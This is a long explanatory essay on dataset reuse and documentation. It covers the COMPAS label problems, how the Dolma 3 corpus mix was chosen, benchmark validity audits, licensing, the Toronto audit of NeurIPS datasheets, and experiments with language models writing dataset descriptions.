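Two problems with the labels in the COMPAS dataset make it hard to conclude that one algorithm is fairer or more accurate than another. The labels record arrests rather than crimes, and they don't match the decision that COMPAS was informing. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial needs a prediction for the months until the trial, but the labels cover two years and include arrests after the case had closed.

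The table also contained a processing mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists removed people with less than two years of records, but only if they had not reoffended. Suppose 200 of a county's 1,000 defendants have less than two years of records. If police rearrested 240 of the other 800, the rearrest rate is 30 percent. Keeping 50 of the 200 because they have already been rearrested raises the rate to 290 out of 850, or 34 percent. Researchers who reused the table apparently accepted it as it was, so an algorithm could do well in their tests by reproducing the mistake.

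Researchers also cannot conclude that a fairer algorithm would make courts fairer. Judges decide what to do with the scores, and many ignore the recommendations. Some studies suggest that judges depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants. Local officials decide which scores count as high. In one study, the chance of another arrest for people labeled "high-risk" ranged from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the tool.

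Some researchers lost track of what the labels meant for the people in the data. In machine learning, the "positive" label is the one a model is trained to detect. Bao and colleagues describe papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer, because "high-risk" was the positive label. Other papers counted being granted bail as the good outcome, although many defendants can't afford to pay it and remain in jail.

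These problems persist partly because of how researchers publish. Reviewers expect authors to compare a new algorithm with older ones on the same data, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges these criticisms but uses COMPAS because the earlier method it improves on was tested on that dataset. It describes the results as a technical comparison only. This is defensible if the question is whether two programs give different results on the same table. For most other questions about algorithms, a simulation is better, as Bao and colleagues suggest, because the researcher knows the true outcomes.

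### Can a general-purpose corpus have a purpose?

A training corpus for a language model, the kind of AI that writes text, may seem to have no particular purpose that could be lost in reuse. The model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so the text supplies the labels and nobody has to choose a target variable. People then use the model for homework, programming, legal letters and many other tasks. Gebru and colleagues accept that creators can't anticipate every use of even an ordinary dataset. A list of intended uses for a corpus of trillions of words would be either very vague or very incomplete.

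But somebody still has to decide which text to include. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI made these decisions for Dolma 3, the corpus it built for its Olmo 3 models. The team wanted the models to be good at reasoning over long documents, coding, following instructions and recalling facts, among other things. They had more than nine trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to choose from and wanted a mix of about six trillion.

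To choose the proportions, they trained many small models, each on a different mix, and tested them on a set of tasks. They used the results to predict how any other mix would perform. If w is the list of proportions and fₜ(w) is the predicted error on task t, they looked for the w that minimizes

[f₁(w) + f₂(w) + … + fₙ(w)] / n

within limits on how often they could repeat the same text. For web pages, the best mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a trial with larger models, it improved the average result but made 13 of 54 tasks slightly worse. When the team chose tests that emphasized question answering, mathematics or coding, they got a different mix each time.

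The average score on these tests therefore works like a target variable for the corpus, and choosing the tests is a value judgment. Adding three more mathematics tests, for example, would give mathematics more weight.

Filters are also designed for a purpose. When the team removed documents containing personal information, they asked whether each type of document was meant for the public. They could keep conference papers, even though these name their authors and their authors' employers, but not bank statements. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, reports keeping only educational and well-documented code. That is sensible for teaching a model to program, but it makes the corpus unsuitable for studying the code that most people write.

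Creators could state aims like these in a few sentences. The Olmo team could write: "We chose this text to make models good at science, mathematics and programming, as measured by the attached tests. We tried to leave out documents that people did not intend to publish." Smaller teams already do something similar. The data statement in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) says that the corpus is for training models on Standard Somali and does not cover Maay Maay, another language variety.

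The objection is still partly right. We can't predict what people will do with the model from a statement about how a team selected text, and the people who wrote the web pages never agreed to any particular use. A purpose statement for a general corpus can explain what its creators were trying to improve, but it can't limit later uses as the city's statement could.

### Do language-model benchmarks measure what they claim?

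If tests decide what goes into a corpus, it matters what those tests measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2 percent of the benchmarks defined the ability or quality being tested, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness," which people understand in different ways. Only about 41 percent of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

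Just over half of the papers (53.4 percent) gave any evidence of construct validity. But when two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this review that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. That seems too strong. A benchmark with a contested definition can still be useful if its creators say which definition they chose, so that readers who prefer another can look for a different benchmark.

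Reuse also causes trouble for the benchmarks, 42.6 percent of which took data from earlier ones. Others took questions from exams for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not show how well the model handles larger numbers. Easy numbers made sense for the students, but someone who turns the questions into a test of AI may not know that they were chosen for this reason.

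Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often had little in common. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings were often as similar between groups as within them, so these benchmarks may not measure separate abilities.

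BBQ is a set of questions meant to measure social bias, but models' accuracy on it tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. So a company could raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning without reducing its bias. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

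When two safety benchmarks agree only weakly, one of them may be faulty, or both may be reasonable but define safety differently. It is hard to tell which without a precise statement of what each benchmark is for.

### The case for reuse

Despite these problems, restricting data to its original purpose would be a serious loss. Collecting data is expensive, and only a few institutions have access to some kinds, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. If everyone had to collect their own, smaller universities would do less research. Shared datasets also let researchers compare their methods directly, which helps a field progress quickly. Collecting new data about people carries its own privacy risks.

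Holding data strictly to its original purpose would also protect bad systems from scrutiny. Journalists used Broward County's arrest records to investigate its risk scores, and researchers used hospitals' blood pressure records to find racial bias in an algorithm. Neither set of records was kept for that purpose, and such reuse is often against the interests of the organizations responsible. The GDPR's exception for research allows some of it.

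People who reuse a dataset should ask whether the data suit the new purpose and whether the new use is fair to the people the data describe. A good remedy should make them answer both questions without preventing valuable reuse.

### Licenses, warnings and access controls

Licenses are the usual way to restrict how people use a dataset, but there is little good evidence that they work. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories offering models trained on the dataset. Three kept the restriction, and the other 18 released their models under licenses that allowed commercial use. It is often unclear whether a dataset's license also covers models trained on it, and some developers assume it doesn't.

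Creators can fix that ambiguity by mentioning models explicitly. But banning commercial use is also a poor way to rule out most harmful uses. A non-commercial license could allow a police force to track protesters and stop a company from checking its product for racial bias. A license that names prohibited uses, as FHIBE's terms do, is closer to what creators usually care about.

Lists of excluded uses also go out of date. In 2007, face recognition worked too badly for anyone to rely on Labeled Faces in the Wild to test commercial products. The warning against this use came twelve years later, when companies were already doing it. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) proposes a label that connects warnings to particular uses, so readers can see which problems matter for their project. It acknowledges that the people writing a label may not identify every use. Peng and colleagues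 suggest that creators handle unexpected derivatives by approving some types in advance and requiring permission for the rest.

Access controls are stronger, because creators can refuse a request before anyone gets the data. They make sense for records that could seriously harm people, such as the city's list of tenants in debt. But somebody has to review the requests, and a creator might refuse a critic. Controls are also much less useful once copies are circulating.

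Creators can sometimes keep a dataset available after it is no longer suitable for its original use. The Boston house prices dataset, for instance, is still public so that people can check old results and study social bias, but its documentation discourages other uses. One reason to keep such a dataset is that retraction can make it harder to investigate systems already trained on the data.

### A new purpose statement for each use

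Reusers can explain why a dataset suits their project, which the original creators can't do if they have never heard of the project. Peng and colleagues think users should study a dataset's documentation and consider whether the dataset is appropriate for their application. They also suggest that conferences could require authors to justify their choice of dataset and confirm that they followed its terms. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to look for ethical problems that arise from their own use, beyond those the creators listed.

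Bean and colleagues want anyone who adapts older data for a benchmark to report that data's strengths and weaknesses, explain what changed, and compare results on the old and new versions. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that can help with part of this by finding the benchmark questions relevant to a user's purpose, so that the user can read them instead of trusting the benchmark's name.

A new purpose statement can be short. Researchers who use the ten-city eviction table to test an algorithm might write: "We use these data to compare error rates between ethnic groups. The labels record eviction filings, which cities count differently, and the ethnic categories are guesses. Our results do not show that the algorithm would treat tenants fairly. Nobody should use our model to screen applicants." Given the problems with the labels and ethnic categories, a reviewer might reasonably ask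 them to use a simulation instead.

The reuser can still write a careless or dishonest statement, and a company that wants to screen tenants may not write one at all. For sensitive data, the city would also need access controls. An honest reuser also needs to know what the labels mean, and the ten-city table no longer shows that the first city left out cases that closed within 30 days. The city could make this definition harder to lose by putting it in the column name, such as "filing_open_after_30_days," and adding a permanent link to the documentation inside the data file.

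## How often creators document the translation, and what difference it makes

People who reuse a dataset can pass on its creators' reasons only if the creators wrote them down. Several research groups have reviewed published documentation. The University of Toronto group looked for an account of how a practical problem became a prediction task, which most of the groups did not do.

### The Toronto audit

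Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their 60 datasets at random from papers that introduced datasets in the NeurIPS track between 2021 and 2023. They used the first 30 to develop their rubric and to check that different people would apply it consistently. The main results come from the other 30, ten from each year. Two reviewers scored each one on all 18 rubric elements.

The reviewers' median agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.75 or above usually counts as excellent. They could read each other's comments and change their scores, so some of this agreement probably came from discussion. In their earlier paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that disagreements fell from 23 to 7 percent of ratings in the round where they introduced such discussions, though they had also revised the rubric.

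All 30 datasets met the minimum standard for suitability (whether the data fit the purpose) and reliability (whether the records reflect what they are meant to represent), as well as for context, purpose and motivation. The three elements on collecting, processing and annotating data each had a pass rate of 93 percent. A hospital that trains a model on its bills could pass all of these by saying only that it wants to find the patients who need the most care, that its records cover all its patients, and how it extracted and cleaned the bills.

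The main text of the paper gives no separate pass rate for "requirements", the element that covers the translation. Fourteen of the 18 elements passed in more than half of the evaluations, and two of the other four never passed. Requirements could be one of the remaining two, or it could have passed in more than half of the evaluations. Only one element met the standard of excellence, a "full" score, in more than half of the evaluations. That element is unlikely to be requirements, because the group says creators most consistently documented the elements closest to building models, such as suitability and reliability. So most creators probably did not discuss both how their formulation could bias the data and what else they could have chosen.

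It is not surprising that papers document purpose more often than translation. Authors can hardly publish a dataset paper without saying what problem the dataset addresses and why existing datasets won't do, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the best-documented areas are the ones authors normally have to report. One paper they assessed stated a clear purpose, which was to let people control assistive devices by speaking instead of typing. A reader might still want to know whether the creators counted a command as successful when the system got every word right or when the device did what the person wanted, and why. Reviewers are less likely to notice when an explanation like that is missing, because the paper seems complete without it.

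The best-documented dataset passed 86 percent of the elements, and the worst passed 39 percent, or seven out of 18. At the standard of excellence, the best dataset earned full scores on half of the elements, and two datasets earned no full scores. No dataset passed on environmental footprint or context awareness, partly because the criteria were strict. To pass on context awareness, creators had to include a dedicated statement about how their own background and position shaped the work. To pass on environmental footprint, they had to give numbers. A low total score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the data are bad.

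The group found no evidence that documentation improved over the three years. The median dataset passed 14 of the 18 elements in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The median share of full scores fell from 29 to 25 to 13 percent, and the share of datasets with structured documentation, such as a datasheet, fell from 80 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2023. During the same period, NeurIPS was adding requirements about file formats, metadata and long-term storage. With only ten datasets a year, the decline could easily be due to chance. The track also grew from 174 accepted papers in 2021 to 322 in 2023, so the mix of authors may have changed.

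The group lists five limitations. The sample may not represent the whole track, and the results depend on the reviewers' judgment. Reviewers who changed a score after a discussion did not rescore the same element for other datasets. The study did not examine whether some kinds of dataset are better documented than others. The last limitation, and the most important for the translation, is that the reviewers could see only what creators had written. A team might have spent several weeks comparing five possible targets and published nothing about it, or chosen one in ten minutes and described the choice well.

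### What other audits counted

The NeurIPS track looks quite good compared with other publications. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data* (2024) compared 232 NeurIPS dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 with papers from data journals, scientific journals that publish descriptions of datasets.

| What the documentation covers | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalizing from the data | 8.1% | 65.1% |
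| Social concerns | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Context of the speech (language datasets only) | 17.2% | 72.2% |
| Infrastructure | 73.7% | 95.6% |

The track encourages authors to attach separate documentation for their dataset, so these differences suggest that people write more about a subject when asked to. The comparison can't prove this, because machine-learning researchers and other scientists produce different kinds of data and have different habits. The gap is smallest for infrastructure, which authors in both places usually described.

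Results also depend heavily on what an audit counts. By the measure in the table, more than half of the NeurIPS papers addressed social concerns. In the Toronto audit, fewer than 20 percent of papers earned even a partial score at the standard of excellence for ethics. These results are compatible because a sentence about privacy might satisfy the NeurIPS measure but not the Toronto standard.

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) examined the documentation of computer vision datasets to see what their creators valued. As Bhardwaj and colleagues summarize it, the creators put building models ahead of building datasets, efficiency ahead of careful curation, and large, diverse collections ahead of the context of the data. They also favored neutrality over disclosing their own point of view. This may help explain why the translation goes unrecorded, since a team that regards its labels as neutral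 facts about the pictures won't see a choice that needs explaining.

These audits check whether documentation covers a subject, but the documentation can also be wrong. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked the documentation of 20 datasets that developers use to train or test AI systems on harmful content. They recorded 31 facts about each dataset separately for Hausa, Swahili and French, and compared each dataset's description with the methods reported in its paper. Some text documented as "native-authored" had been machine-translated from English. An audit that checked only whether the creators had stated the text's origin would have missed this error.

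Onuoha and colleagues looked for six kinds of gap, including problems with origins, annotation and access, but not unexplained choices about what to measure. Their audit therefore doesn't show whether a dataset's creators explained, for example, why they treated one insult as hate speech and another as merely offensive.

### Why creators leave it out

The comparison of templates showed that most have no question about the translation. The person who writes the documentation often isn't the one who benefits from it. Even a willing team may find the translation hard to write down.

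Much of what the team knows is tacit, meaning that people use it without putting it into words. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite interviews by Heger and colleagues (2022), in which machine-learning practitioners said such knowledge could be lost if nobody documents it. They also cite a study of curators at ICPSR, a large archive of social science data. The curators first pictured the finished dataset, then used their judgment to interpret the standards and find solutions. Someone working this way may not remember choosing a target. Last year's bills may have seemed like the obvious column to the hospital's analyst.

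Researchers in this field also get more recognition for a model's performance than for work on data, so time spent explaining a label may seem wasted. A frank explanation can be embarrassing too. "We used bills because they were already in the system" is useful to a reader, but it sounds less scientific than a paragraph about the importance of health care.

Bhardwaj and colleagues noticed something similar with a much less sensitive datasheet question, which is whether the dataset has a permanent identifier. An identifier helps people find a dataset after its web address stops working. Creators without one often gave evasive or misleading answers, but the creators of a dataset of brain measurements openly said they had no identifier yet and were looking into their options. The reviewers praised this answer even though it revealed a weakness. A team that chose its target for convenience could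 be just as open about it.

Creators may also think the consequences are someone else's responsibility. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a review by David Liu and colleagues (2022) of the impact statements in NeurIPS papers from 2021. Dataset creators felt they couldn't control how malicious people might misuse their work. Authors typically left it to other practitioners to identify and prevent harm, or wrote that the risks were the same as in the rest of their field. This reasoning doesn't apply to a bad proxy, which can hurt people even when everyone uses the dataset as its creators intended.

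It can also be unclear how much a team has to explain. Many datasets are built from older ones, and people who combine eviction records from ten cities may not know why one of those cities chose its definition. Even trained reviewers in the Toronto project disagreed about which parts of the process creators should have to document. The group suggests borrowing a principle from archives, that creators should document everything they did themselves and point to other people's documentation for the rest. If a city published no reasons for its definition, the team combining the records could say so and explain why it used the label anyway.

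### Does documentation change what people do?

Audits can't show whether this documentation has any effect. The best-known experiment on the question is Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave engineers a machine-learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. Those who did consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one.

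This is encouraging, because busy engineers might have ignored the datasheet. But the sample was small, and an engineer who remarks that a dataset seems unfair may still use it, especially with a deadline and no alternative. A datasheet can also help only with problems that a reader can notice from its text. An engineer reading the hospital's datasheet might ask about patients' privacy but not question the sentence "the label is total medical spending."

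The closest evidence on the translation itself comes from Zhang and Coston's experiment with AI models, described earlier. A few sentences of explanation were enough to get suitable code from the newer models almost every time. An initial formulation could easily include such sentences, but the researchers wrote theirs knowing which mistake they wanted to prevent, and a real team may not know what its readers will overlook.

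Both experiments concern people or models using an existing dataset. Neither the experiments nor the audits show that writing documentation leads creators to build better datasets or reduces harm to people. Comparing well-documented datasets with poorly documented ones would not settle the question, because a careful team is likely to choose better labels and write better documentation even if neither causes the other.

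A fair test would assign teams at random. Researchers could give every team the same hospital records and the same aim of finding the sickest patients. Half the teams would have to write down at least two possible targets, and the case for each, before opening the data. The researchers would then check the patients each team selected against a measure of health that no team had seen.

Such a test would need many teams. Suppose 60 percent of teams would normally choose cost and the writing exercise reduced this to 40 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the required number in each group is roughly

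n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

or about 190 teams in all. That would be expensive with professional data scientists, but a large university course could manage it. Researchers could also run the test on AI agents, although the results might not carry over to people.

### Documentation that language models write

Language models can write much of the documentation with little human effort. How well this works depends on whether people have already written down the required information.

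Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, tested models on 12 papers from two data journals. Their software splits a paper into passages, finds those most relevant to a question, and instructs the model to answer from them alone. It then gives the model follow-up questions, such as which of a few categories the answer fits. Papers use different words for the same thing, such as "collection" and "acquisition", so the software first checks which word a paper uses. The researchers had already described the papers by hand, so they could compare the models' answers with their own.

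GPT-3.5 was right 81 percent of the time and FLAN-UL2 69 percent, though GPT-3.5 was more likely to hallucinate. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. The list of things to extract includes a dataset's purposes, the gap it fills, and recommended uses, but not the reasons for choosing a target or the alternatives to it. A question about these would be easy to add. For many papers, the correct answer would be that the document doesn't include this information, which would be useful for a reviewer to know.

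Writing a description from the data alone is riskier. In *Less Is More*, Gan, Das and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to describe 252 datasets from London's public data portal. The models saw only a dataset's title in the first version, the title and column names in the second, and a few rows of data as well in the third. Another language model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including how well they explained the dataset's purpose.

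On average, all four models scored highest when given only the title. Adding column names lowered the scores by 0.07 to 0.22 points, and adding sample rows then raised them by 0.02 to 0.12. The explanation of purpose was among the qualities that declined most, because the models began to list columns instead. Given only the title "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", one model wrote fluently about helping policymakers reduce poverty, but it also guessed at the variables and made up where the data came from.

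The scoring model also usually rated the generated descriptions above the publishers' own. Descriptions generated from the title, columns and rows won for between 73 and 93 percent of datasets. Gan and colleagues warn that a language model may favor the style of other language models and mark down a short, accurate description. No people rated the texts. The differences between the three versions are also small, and larger models might behave differently. But the study shows how a made-up purpose can get a good score when the scoring model cannot check it.

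More capable models will make fewer mistakes about what a file contains, but they can't recover a reason that left no trace. Suppose that the hospital either compared cost with diagnoses and preferred cost (history A), or never thought of using anything else (history B). If both histories would have produced the same table, D, then Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

The table doesn't make either history more likely, so the model can only use general information about how often hospitals do one or the other. If history B is true of 80 percent of such datasets, a model that always gives history B will be right 80 percent of the time. It will be wrong about every team that did compare its options, and readers won't be able to tell from the text which datasets those are.

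Real tables sometimes contain clues. A column of diagnosis counts that the final model never used would suggest someone had considered using it. Emails, meeting notes and code comments may contain the actual reason, and a language model could search thousands of them much faster than a person. The team could also use a language model to interview its members during the project about what else they could have predicted and why they decided against it. In each case, the reason comes from the people who made the decision.

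Conference software already divides the work in a similar way. NeurIPS tells authors in its 2026 guidelines that the main hosting platforms automatically fill in only the "core" fields of a Croissant file, and authors have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves. An author could paste in a language model's answers, but a reviewer who suspects this could ask for something only the team would know, such as when it chose the target and who disagreed.

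### Do templates invite box-ticking?

Critics of templates say that people fill them in to satisfy a rule, without thinking about the answers, and there is good evidence that this happens. In their earlier paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 25 NeurIPS datasets. Six had none. Thirteen had a datasheet, and most of the remaining six had only a checklist. They found weaknesses in all but five of the 19 sets of documents.

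Some answers were nearly empty. In one datasheet, the answer to whether anyone would update the dataset was "GitHub". Other answers were false. The creators of a video dataset ticked "yes" when asked whether their paper discussed its limitations and possible harm to society, but the reviewers found no discussion of either. The creators of a dataset for detecting depression said they had discussed possible harm in a particular section, but that section covered only technical limitations.

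The most relevant case for purpose statements is RELLISUR, a dataset for improving dark, low-resolution photographs. Its creators changed the standard datasheet by leaving out the question about which tasks people should not use the dataset for, while keeping the information about which tasks they should use it for. Readers who don't know the standard datasheet would have no reason to think anything was missing.

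A template can therefore do some harm, because a completed form looks like evidence of careful work. It may also take time that a team would have spent on a better explanation. If NeurIPS made acceptance depend on the Toronto rubric's minimum standard, many authors would soon include one sentence about how they formulated the problem. The pass rate for requirements would rise, perhaps to 100 percent, even if nobody chose a target differently. High agreement between reviewers would not prevent this, since they could all agree that the sentence was there.

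But these examples don't show that creators would do better without templates. Reviewers could catch the false answers because the forms required creators to make a definite claim and, in the depression case, to say which section supported it. Without a form, the discussion of harm would still have been missing, and nobody would have been accountable for claiming it was there. The comparison with data journals also suggests that prompts lead people to write about subjects they would otherwise leave out. And an engineer in Boyd's experiment could benefit from an accurate datasheet whatever its author's motives.

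Questions that can be answered "yes" are the easiest to treat as box-ticking. If a conference asks, "Did you consider alternative formulations?", many people will just tick the box. The conference would learn more by asking, "What was your second choice of target, and what would have made you choose it?" The hospital might answer that it would have chosen the number of chronic conditions if it had thought that some sick patients cost it less than others. A reviewer could then ask whether anyone had checked for that difference in cost.
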